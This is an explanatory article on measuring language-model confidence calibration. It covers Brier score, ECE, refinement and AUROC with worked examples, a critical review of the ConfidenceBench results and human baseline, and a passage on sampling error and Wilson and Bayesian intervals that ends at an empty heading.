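# What a narrow confidence benchmark can and cannot show about a language model

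## What calibration is and how it is scored

A confidence benchmark tests how well a large language model judges its own answers. The tester asks the model a set of questions, has it estimate the probability that each of its answers is right, and then checks those probabilities against the results. Most benchmarks record only accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) examined the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of capability and safety results but no measure of confidence, though they offer the count as an illustration rather than a full survey.

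ConfidenceBench, a 200-question test published in July 2026, covers little besides confidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) call it a targeted stress test (a test whose conditions are chosen to provoke a particular failure) and say it is not a comprehensive measure of general capability. How much such a narrow test can establish depends partly on its scoring formulas, which have some odd properties.

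### Stated confidence and calibration

Stated confidence is the probability, given by the model in words or numbers, that its own answer is correct. Researchers can also use other signals. A language model writes text piece by piece and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, so anyone with access to those probabilities can compute a confidence from them. Hedging and refusals carry information too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that these signals are not interchangeable, because a model's internal probabilities can match its accuracy well while its written percentages match it badly, or the reverse. Users mostly see only the text, which is a good reason to test what it contains. However, the result then also depends on the elicitation, meaning the prompt and answer format that the tester uses to obtain the number.

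Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers at that confidence that are correct. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. The idea is older than machine learning and comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes the UK Met Office on what an 80% chance of rain means. A dry day does not make the forecast wrong, but over many days with that forecast, it should rain on about 80% of them. Checking whether a model is calibrated therefore requires groups of answers rather than a single one.

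Take a model, call it Model A, that answers ten questions. On five of them it states 90% and gets four right. On the other five it states 50% and gets three right. Where it claimed 90% it earned 80%, so it was overconfident there, and where it claimed 50% it earned 60%, so it was underconfident. (Ten answers are far too few to establish either tendency in a real model, but they keep the sums short.)

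A reliability diagram plots this comparison. The horizontal axis shows stated confidence and the vertical axis shows the share of correct answers, with one point for each group of answers. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Model A shows both, with one point just below the diagonal at (0.9, 0.8) and another just above it at (0.5, 0.6).

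Real forecasts rarely take only two values, so someone has to sort them into ranges, or bins. Silva Filho and colleagues use bins ten percentage points wide to plot 123 rain forecasts that the meteorologist Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40–49% bin, or 53%, so that point sits above the diagonal. When they redraw the diagram with five bins, most of the points shift off centre, and with two bins most of the information is lost. Very narrow bins each hold too few forecasts to give a steady percentage. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) proposes using an algorithm to set the bins from the data, so that two analysts with the same forecasts draw the same diagram.

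### The calibration gap and expected calibration error

A diagram is awkward to rank models by, and most studies reduce it to a number. Write pᵢ for the stated confidence on question i, as a number between 0 and 1, and yᵢ for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With n questions, the calibration gap is mean stated confidence minus accuracy:

Gap = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

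A positive gap means the model is overconfident overall, and a negative gap means it is underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) takes the same measure from psychology and calls it overconfidence. Model A has a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.70, so its gap is 0. Its confidence was too high in one group and too low in the other by the same amount, so the errors cancelled.

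Expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents that cancelling between bins. The analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the distance between confidence and accuracy in each bin without regard to sign, and averages the distances, with more weight for fuller bins. If bin k holds nₖ answers with mean confidence cₖ, and a share aₖ of them is correct, then:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · |cₖ − aₖ|

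Each of Model A's two groups contains half the answers and has a gap of 0.10 between average confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10.

That figure depends on keeping the two groups in separate bins. If all ten answers go into one bin, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.70 and the ECE drops to 0, although the model has not changed. Splitting a bin can raise the ECE or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. There is no agreed number of bins; ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten of equal width, while Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%. An ECE of 0.10 may come from an overconfident model or an underconfident one, so many studies also report the gap.

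### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A right answer at 90% confidence scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81. An answer at 50% scores 0.25 whether it is right or wrong. Model A's total is therefore 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.10, and its Brier score is 0.21. Brier scores range from 0, for a model that is always certain and right, to 1, for one that is always certain and wrong.

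Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score at the US Weather Bureau to deal with a problem of incentives. Under many scoring systems a forecaster could do better by "hedging" or "playing the system" than by reporting what he actually expected. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are double those given here.)

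Statisticians now describe the property he was after with the term proper scoring rule: a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. The rule is strictly proper if no other report does equally well, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, list the Brier score among the strictly proper ones. The proof takes a line of algebra. Suppose a model believes that its answer has probability q of being right, and states p. It expects a penalty of (1 − p)² with probability q and a penalty of p² with probability 1 − q, which gives:

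q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the stated confidence p. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model states its true belief. If that belief is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50%, and 0.30 for stating 100%.

The squaring is essential because without it, the model could lower its expected penalty by exaggerating. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and the outcome, the same model would expect 0.42 for an honest 70% and only 0.30 for a false 100%. ECE is not proper either, as the constant forecaster below shows.

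A proper scoring rule guarantees that a forecaster cannot expect to gain by misreporting its belief, but it does not make the forecaster report honestly. Brier's colleagues knew the formula and had reason to care about their results. In ConfidenceBench, however, the model is prompted for a probability from 0 to 100, and the prompt does not include the scoring rule, so any honesty in the model's answer must come from its training.

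### Calibration and refinement

A Brier score of 0.21 is hard to interpret on its own, because it mixes two things. The algebra above separates them. Apply it to a group of answers that all carry the same stated confidence cₖ, with a share aₖ correct, and the mean squared error in the group comes to (cₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ). Averaging over the groups gives the formula in *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021):

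Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(cₖ − aₖ)² + Σₖ (nₖ/n) aₖ(1 − aₖ)

The calibration term is the weighted sum of the squared distances (cₖ − aₖ)². For Model A it is 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.01. Refinement is the weighted sum of the aₖ(1 − aₖ), the part of the Brier score that remains when calibration is perfect. For Model A it is 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.2) + 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.20. The two terms add up to 0.21. They equal the Brier score exactly only if every group holds a single confidence value; wide bins leave a remainder.

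*Calibeating* (2022) describes refinement as the lowest Brier score that anyone could reach by relabelling the groups. If an engineer replaced Model A's every "90%" with 80% and every "50%" with 60%, the calibration term would fall to zero and the Brier score would fall to 0.20. Further relabelling would not help, because the engineer cannot tell which of the five answers now marked 80% is wrong. To get below 0.20, the model would have to separate right answers from wrong ones better, or answer more questions correctly.

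A lower refinement figure is better, although the word suggests the opposite, which may be why Silva Filho and colleagues write "refinement loss". They also list older names for the two terms, with "validity" and "reliability" for calibration and "sharpness" and "resolution" for refinement. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves a version of the split between calibration and refinement for every proper scoring rule, not only the Brier score.

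### The constant forecaster

Model B states 70% on all ten questions and also gets seven right. All its answers fall into one group, with confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.70, so its gap and its ECE are both 0. Its reliability diagram has a single point, on the diagonal. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21, the same as Model A's.

Model B has the better ECE, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to double-check, whereas a user of Model A would do well to start with the answers at 50%. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) reflects this difference. It is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no separation between correct and wrong answers, and 1 means complete separation.

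| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 90% on five answers, 50% on five | 70% on all ten |
| Correct answers | 4 and 3 | 7 |
| Calibration gap | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Calibration term | 0.01 | 0 |
| Refinement | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The result for Model B holds at any accuracy. Let a forecaster have accuracy a and state a every time. A share a of its answers is right and costs (1 − a)² each; the remaining share, 1 − a, is wrong and costs a² each. The Brier score is then:

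a(1 − a)² + (1 − a)a² = a(1 − a)[(1 − a) + a] = a(1 − a)

No other constant does as well, because stating c instead of a adds (c − a)² to the score. Brier made the same point with ten real forecasts, where rain fell three times. On his doubled scale, a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 and a constant 20% would have scored 0.44, while the forecaster's actual, varied probabilities scored 0.19. He concluded that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not by itself show that forecasts are useful.

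*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports near-constant confidence in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images. On clean images its stated confidence fell into a single bin, and the reliability diagram did not distinguish it from a confidence computed from the model's internal probabilities. The AUROC was 0.49 for the stated confidence and 0.92 for the internal one. In most conditions the ECE of both signals was low, roughly 0.02 to 0.12, because the model was accurate and confident nearly everywhere. In one low-light condition the ECE of the stated confidence rose to 0.650.

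That jump shows how much a constant forecaster's calibration depends on the questions. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration is always a property of a model's confidence together with a particular set of questions. Their proof uses the subset of questions that the model gets wrong. On Model B's three wrong answers, for instance, confidence is 70% and accuracy is 0%. This subset is unfair, since any model that stated confidence above zero would fail on it, but splitting questions by topic or difficulty can produce a smaller gap of the same kind.

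The formula a(1 − a) peaks at 0.25 when accuracy is 50% and falls on both sides, so a less accurate model can get a better score. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and states 25% confidence scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which is the baseline that ffrench-Constant and colleagues use in ConfidenceBench. Model B is also perfectly calibrated and gets nearly three times as many answers right, but its score of 0.21 is worse. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same situations. Two weather forecasters in one town meet that condition because they predict the same rain, but two language models that take the same test do not quite meet it, because each predicts whether its own answers are right. A Brier score therefore needs to be reported with the model's accuracy.

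### Capability and validity

A general capability measure is a score, usually combined from many tasks, that is meant to reflect a model's overall ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) built one from twelve benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. A confidence benchmark has a different purpose, and two terms from psychological testing help in judging whether it serves that purpose.

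Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A confidence benchmark is meant to measure how well a model can tell its likely successes from its likely failures and report the odds. ffrench-Constant and colleagues concede that the probabilities they collected may partly reflect instruction-following or the framing of the prompt. To the extent that they do, the test measures something else.

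Discriminant validity is evidence that a test does not just repeat a test of something else. The constant forecaster shows why we can't assume a Brier score has it. If the forecaster's accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, and the one confidence level it states rises to match, its score improves from 0.21 to 0.09, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Among such models that are right more than half the time, ranking by Brier score would give the same order as ranking by accuracy.

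## ConfidenceBench, a 200-question test of confidence alone

### The case for a separate test

Suppose a hospital uses a model to read X-rays, and the model misses a fracture. If it reported 40% confidence, a radiologist will probably check the image and catch the mistake. If it reported 99%, a radiologist may never see the image. An accuracy benchmark scores both cases the same. ffrench-Constant and colleagues built ConfidenceBench around the difference between them. In their view, a wrong answer given with low confidence can still be useful, but one given with high confidence can do harm.

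They list several uses for reliable confidence figures: an engineer could pass hard questions to a stronger model, have the model decline to answer, ask a person to check, or use extra computation only where the model is unsure. All of these need a cut-off, and a cut-off fails if the figures are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025) introduces KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from prediction markets (where people bet on future events), and tests five leading models on it. When the models stated more than 90% confidence, they were wrong 27% of the time on average. A company that skipped human review for those answers because it expected at most one error in ten would get more than one in four.

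The KalshiBench results suggest that accuracy can't stand in for a measure of confidence, because more capable models don't necessarily judge their own answers better. The five models' accuracy ranged only from 64% to 69%, but the worst calibration error was about three times the best. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a similar mismatch on RadLE 2.0, a test of 200 radiology cases that deducts points for confident errors and gives zero for "I don't know". Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the 16 models, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the main score, which combines accuracy with confidence.

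Developers could also record confidence on existing benchmarks, but the questions may not be suitable for testing it. *ConfBench for Vision-Language Models on Document Extraction*, which is unrelated to ConfidenceBench, points out that ordinary document benchmarks consist mostly of clean, high-quality samples. Models rarely make mistakes on these, which leaves too few hard cases to check whether low confidence matches low accuracy. The ConfBench team therefore degraded its documents in 20 controlled ways, producing 1,346 variants that cover the whole range of accuracy.

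Scale Labs' *MASK*, a test of honesty, is also a precedent. It measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, because a model can know the facts and still lie. The testers first establish what the model believes and then compare its later statements with that belief, so a model with false beliefs can still do well on honesty. ConfidenceBench cannot isolate confidence as cleanly, because it compares stated confidence with whether the answer is right, so accuracy affects the score.

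### What a stress test can prove

Engineers stress-test a system by pushing it beyond normal operating conditions to find weaknesses. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to models that judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They sorted a sample of the best model's mistakes by cause, then wrote programs to generate thousands of new sentence pairs with the same difficulties.

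One program swapped a word for its opposite, so that "I love the Cinderella story" became "I hate the Cinderella story". The model had scored 74% on the standard test but scored 15% on these pairs, below the 33% expected from random guessing. Another program added "and false is not true" to the second sentence. This doesn't change the right answer, but the model's accuracy fell to about 40%.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this approach into a general procedure called CheckList. They argued that the single overall score of an ordinary benchmark hides where a model fails. In CheckList, the tester draws up a grid with abilities, such as handling negation, in the rows and types of test in the columns, then fills the cells with many simple cases. They tried it on commercial products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that judge whether a text is positive or negative.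 All three misjudged at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", although models for this task were as accurate as people on the usual benchmarks.

A result like that shows that the products have a weakness, even if we don't know how common such sentences are. Success is much weaker evidence. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test questions that changed the right answer. They warn that tests of this kind have "only negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model has not mastered the task, but a pass cannot show that it has, because nobody can write out every case. They say the same of the tests by Naik and colleagues.

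The cause of a failure can also be unclear. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of these methods, describes how Liu and colleagues investigated this by training failing models on part of a stress test. If a model then does well, its original training probably just lacked such examples, but if it still fails, it may be unable to learn the skill. Similarly, a model that does badly on ConfidenceBench may have no usable signal of its likely errors, or it may have one that isn't reflected in the number it writes down, as with the internal probabilities of Qwen2-VL-2B.

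### The questions and the procedure

ConfidenceBench has 50 multiple-choice questions in each of four categories, all with four options. The first author wrote them without help from a language model. One example from each category gives the flavour:

- **Spatial reasoning.** Someone puts a marble into a mug with a hole in the bottom, then turns the mug upside down on a table. Where is the marble?
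- **High-precision mathematics.** Take the third decimal digit of √867, multiply it by √456, and round to the nearest whole number. (√867 is 29.4448…, so the digit is 4, and 4 × 21.354 rounds to 85. A slip at any step leads to a wrong number that looks just as reasonable.)
- **Word lookup.** Which word comes fifth in the seventh chapter of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*?
- **Unknowable.** What colour was a particular street-corner kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026?

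ConfidenceBench uses categories chosen to provoke different failures. For instance, a model trained on a lot of text about Harry Potter may be too confident about a sentence it only partly recalls, while the kiosk question tests whether the model will report low confidence when it is guessing.

Models must answer each question with a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100 for their confidence. The prompt defines 100 as certain, 50 as a coin flip, and 25 as a random guess among the four options. The team ran 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through all 200 questions three times, for 600 responses per model. The questions are private so that developers cannot train on them.

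Some models refuse to answer or give a reply with no readable choice. The stated rule is then to pick an option at random and record 25% confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues reject dropping such responses because that would make models that refuse most often on difficult questions look better than they are.

### Results

The table gives the average of the three runs, with models in order of Brier score.

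| | Answers counted | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 600 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 600 | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| Human tester (one run) | 200 | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 577 | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 High | 587 | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 527 | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 488 | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 |
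| GPT-5 Low | 581 | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 600 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 600 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 600 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 600 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 591 | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 561 | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 600 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 600 | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

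Five of the 15 models did worse than the blind-guessing baseline of 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in every category. Nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its accuracy hardly varied with them. Overconfidence on the spatial and word-lookup questions accounted for most of its poor score. A stress test is useful for finding severe overconfidence like this on particular kinds of question, which gives users reason to distrust the model's high confidence figures.

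Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of confidence, and it was right more often when its confidence was higher. It was somewhat underconfident in all four categories. Nearly all the models had high accuracy and similarly high confidence in mathematics.

The paper's main claim is that higher accuracy does not always mean better calibration, because the most accurate model (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) is not the best calibrated (Claude Opus 4.6). That pair is rather weak evidence, since their Brier scores are equal to three decimal places. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lower in the table, are a better example. Both got about 69% of their answers right, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE was about twice as high (0.198 against 0.096).

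ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report that larger models have better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, and that reasoning effort helps. GPT-5 Low, Standard and High are the same model with different amounts of reasoning, and their Brier scores were 0.141, 0.117 and 0.121, so the gain stopped at the middle setting. On KalshiBench, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* found that extra reasoning made the calibration of GPT-5.2 worse. The models and questions differ, so both findings may be right, but together they do not support a general rule that more reasoning improves calibration.

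ConfidenceBench acknowledges that its results come from 200 English multiple-choice questions and may not carry over to other subjects, languages and cultures, or to long answers and conversations. It also acknowledges that keeping the questions private limits outside auditing. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which were both tested on RadLE 2.0, are newer than any model in the table, and no ConfidenceBench scores for them seem to have appeared by October 2026. A public leaderboard is still only planned.

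### Clues in the unknowable questions

The unknowable questions should be the simplest to interpret. If nobody can work out the answer, a model should be right about 25% of the time and should state 25% confidence. However, ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that high-performing models stated 25% but were right far more often, and they treat this as underconfidence.

It may equally mean that the questions are not unknowable. There are only 50 of them, so luck could explain part of the excess, but the questions and options may also contain clues. A model could know which colour is usual for kiosks in Madrid. It could also pick up on the habits of the question writer, who had to invent three wrong colours to go with each real one. Gardner and colleagues describe such patterns in much larger datasets. In DROP, a reading test, the most common answer to questions that begin "How many" is 2.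 Small groups of writers tend to leave traces of their style, and ConfidenceBench has only one writer.

To find out where the clue comes from, one could show the models the four options without the question. If they still beat 25%, the clue is in the options. If they don't, it more likely comes from knowledge about the world, in which case the models were underconfident and only the category's name is wrong. Even then, the prompt defines 25 as guessing at random, so a model that writes 25 may be labelling its answer a guess, as instructed, without having estimated its chances.

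The Brier score makes such clues expensive. Suppose a model states 25% on every unknowable question and gets a share a of them right. Each right answer costs 0.75² and each wrong one 0.25², so its Brier score is:

0.5625a + 0.0625(1 − a) = 0.0625 + 0.5a

A model that answers "25%" throughout scores 0.1875 at 25% accuracy and 0.2625, which is worse, at 40% accuracy. So if there are clues, its score gets worse as its guesses get better, even though this category was supposed to reward admitting ignorance.

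### The missing refusals

The results table does not seem to follow the stated rule for refusals. According to its caption, the answer counts exclude refusals, and GPT-5 Nano's count is 488 out of 600. The scores probably exclude refusals too, judging by the accuracy figures. If all 600 responses counted, average accuracy would be a whole number divided by 600. No whole number gives GPT-5 Standard's accuracy of 0.766, because 459/600 is 0.765 and 460/600 rounds to 0.767. Four of the other six models that refused questions also have accuracies that don't fit a total of 600, while all eight models that refused none have accuracies that do.

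If GPT-5 Nano's 112 refusals count as random guesses at 25%, its Brier score rises from 0.133 to about 0.143 and it drops one place, behind GPT-5 Low. The rest of the order stays the same. Its accuracy changes more, falling from 70.5% to about 62%. Leaving out refusals therefore inflates the accuracy of the models that refused most, which the paper's rule was meant to prevent.

Most refusals came on the word-lookup questions, and in most of those the model declined to reproduce text from a copyrighted book. Recording these refusals as 25% confidence, as the rule requires, treats a policy about quotation as doubt about the answer. But leaving refusals out gives some models an easier test than others. It would be clearer to publish the score both with and without refusals, next to the refusal rate.

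### How good are people at this?

*Confidence Bench*, the website for an earlier 100-question version of ConfidenceBench from early 2025, claimed that human performance was "far ahead" of every model tested. Models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and total scores could run from −10,000 to +1,000. A right answer at full confidence therefore earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 100, so a model that always claimed full confidence needed about 91% accuracy to break even. The website does not explain how it scored the levels in between. The human tester scored 397, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with −574, GPT-4o with −2,038 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with −3,714.

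By July 2026, two models had slightly better Brier scores than the human tester. The models had improved since the earlier result, but the scoring formula, the confidence scale and the number of questions had also changed, so the two results do not measure how fast models caught up.

The newer comparison also rests on one volunteer, who answered all 200 questions in a single session of three hours and twenty minutes, with internet access and exactly one minute per question. Models don't tire over a session that long, and it is unclear whether internet access makes up for the time limit. The best models lead only narrowly, with a score of 0.103 to the volunteer's 0.105. If one wrong answer the volunteer gave at 90% confidence had been right, the volunteer's score would have improved by 0.80/200, or 0.004.

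The human figures also contain an error somewhere. The paper gives the volunteer's accuracy as 88% in mathematics, 92% in spatial reasoning, 56% in word lookup and 28% on the unknowable questions. With 50 questions in each category, that comes to 44 + 46 + 28 + 14 = 132 right answers, or 66%, but the paper's overall figure is 70.5%, which would require 141.

These limitations matter because ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that leading models can match or exceed the human baseline on tasks of this kind. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that claims of "super-human" performance often depend on baselines that are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support them. A baseline of one person seems a clear example of this problem. On RadLE 2.0, which used a panel of radiologists, the humans were still well ahead, with a score of 988.7 out of 2,000 against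 758 for the best model, according to The Decoder.

Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) made a more serious human comparison in *GRACE*. They held live quiz competitions in which a moderator reads out a series of clues that get easier and all point to the same answer. A team interrupts, or "buzzes", as soon as it is confident enough to answer. Buzzing too early risks a wrong answer and waiting too long lets the other side go first, so players have a reason to judge their own knowledge well. Seventeen human teams and three models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7b-Instruct) played 93 matches on 243 questions, producing 1,749 data points across human and model teams.

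People were better calibrated than the models, even though most of them were less accurate than the strongest models for much of each question. In a separate survey of fifteen players, people were more than 50% likely to buzz on a correct guess on most questions, while the models stayed below 45%. People were also usually less likely than the models to buzz on a wrong guess.

GRACE has its own bias, though. Its question writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses and confidence as they worked, and the researchers encouraged clues that drew confident wrong answers from it. Nobody tailored clues to mislead the human players in this way. The researchers also set the confidence threshold at which the models buzzed, using data from ordinary quiz questions that had not been written to fool models. Some of the models' overconfidence may therefore come from applying that threshold to harder questions.

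The team also proposes a new metric, CalScore, which has a flaw that the Brier score avoids. At each clue it multiplies the model's confidence c by +1 if the guess is right and by −1 if it is wrong, with more weight on clues that come before most human teams have answered. If the guess has probability q of being right, the expected product is:

qc − (1 − q)c = (2q − 1)c

A higher product is better, so the model scores best by stating 100% whenever q is above one half. For example, a model that assigns its answer a 60% chance of being right would score higher by stating 100% than by stating 60%. The buzzing data are better evidence about calibration than CalScore.

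The human players' results in those data also varied widely, even though all the players were experienced, with an average of five and a half years of quiz competition among those surveyed. At its peak, the top quarter of teams had more than twice the best model's rate of correct buzzes, but not every team beat the models. Sung and colleagues warn that such differences in skill can greatly affect the outcome of a human–model comparison. With a single volunteer, there is no way to tell where in that range the person falls.

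## What 200 questions can tell apart

ConfidenceBench's 200 questions are a fairly small sample. Another 200 in the same style would have given every model a somewhat different score, and some of the gaps between models in the results table are probably smaller than that difference.

### Run-to-run variation and sampling error

ffrench-Constant and colleagues report each model's score with a standard deviation across the three runs. For the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, that standard deviation is 0.0, because the model got exactly 149 of the 200 questions right every time. It would be a mistake to conclude that we now know its accuracy on such questions to the decimal place. All three runs used the same questions, so the standard deviation reflects only how much the results change when the model sees those questions again. It tells us nothing about how the model would do on other questions.

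This second uncertainty is sampling error. Its usual measure is the standard error, the typical distance between the score on a sample of questions and the score on the whole pool that the sample came from. If a model gets a share a of n independent questions right, then:

Standard error = √(a(1 − a)/n)

A 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If testers drew fresh questions many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. ConfidenceBench doesn't publish these intervals, so the ones given here are calculated from its published figures. Claude Opus 4.6 got 76% right, which gives a standard error of √(0.76 × 0.24/200) = 0.030 and an interval of about ±6 points, from 70% to 82%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the interval would take four times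 as many questions, or 800.

It is tempting to use n = 600, since each model gave 600 answers. That would shrink the interval to ±3.4 points, but it would be wrong, because a model's second and third answers to a question tend to repeat its first. Suppose the model has a certain chance of getting each question right on any one run. The term a(1 − a) then splits into B, the variation in that chance between questions, and W, the luck that remains from run to run within a question. With n questions and R runs:

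Standard error = √((B + W/R)/n)

Extra runs reduce W's contribution to the standard error but not B's. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.018 across runs, which squared gives an estimate of 0.00032 for W/n. Subtracting this from the square of the single-run standard error, 0.00091, leaves 0.00059 for B/n. Three runs bring the standard error down from 0.030 to 0.026, or about ±5.2 points, and a thousand runs would bring it down only to ±4.8. These figures are rough because three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate of W is zero, so the extra runs don't reduce the standard error.

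A similar problem arises when several questions refer to one passage of text, since a model that misreads the passage will tend to get them all wrong. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes the correction that Miller (2024) recommends for such clusters of questions. Miller starts with the ordinary formula above and adds a term for every pair of answers in the same cluster. The term is positive when both answers are right or both are wrong, and negative when only one is right.

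The same correction works for repeated runs if each question is treated as a cluster of three answers. If the three runs agree on every question, the ordinary part of the squared standard error is a(1 − a)/600, and pairs of answers to the same question add 2a(1 − a)/600. The total is a(1 − a)/200, the same as for a single run.

All these formulas treat the questions as a random draw from a larger pool, but one person wrote them, so the intervals leave out any bias from the writer's choices. The intervals are also slightly too wide if every new version would have 50 questions per category, because the mix of easy and hard questions would then vary less than in a random draw. For the human volunteer, whose accuracy ranged from 28% to 92% across categories, accounting for this would narrow the interval by about a sixth.

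### Intervals for small sets

Category scores are much less precise than the score on the whole test. The volunteer got 14 of the 50 unknowable questions right, or 28%, with a standard error of 0.063. The 95% interval runs from about 16% to 40%, which includes the 25% expected from guessing. The error in the volunteer's category figures is another reason for caution. On a single run, a model would need at least 19 out of 50, or 38%, for the interval to exclude 25%. The claim that leading models beat chance on these questions depends on whether they scored about that high.

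With so few questions, even the interval formula becomes unreliable. It relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper), under which the average of many independent values roughly follows a bell curve. To test how many questions are enough, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy. For each value, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy.

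At 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test's own answers thousands of times, also fell short. Two alternatives did well at every size. One is the Wilson interval, which for z = 1.96 is:

[a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The other method is Bayesian. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. For S right answers out of n, this gives a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it. An older "exact" method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time but is wider than necessary.

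The table compares the standard and Wilson intervals, again by arithmetic.

| Right answers | Standard 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 152 of 200 | 70% to 82% | 70% to 81% |
| 14 of 50 | 16% to 40% | 17% to 42% |
| 8 of 12 | 40% to 93% | 39% to 86% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% to 100% | 76% to 100% |

At 200 questions the choice of method hardly matters. In the last row, however, the standard formula implies that a model with twelve right answers out of twelve will never make a mistake. Bowyer and colleagues found similar problems on a real 20-question test of tool use, where some intervals had no width and others went beyond 100%. They don't say how many questions make the standard method safe, because that depends on the case. They recommend always using the better methods, because these are just as easy to apply and no worse on large tests.

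For clustered questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters produced intervals that contained the true accuracy as often as they should at every test size. On small tests, intervals using Miller's correction contained it too rarely.

### When is a gap between Brier scores real?

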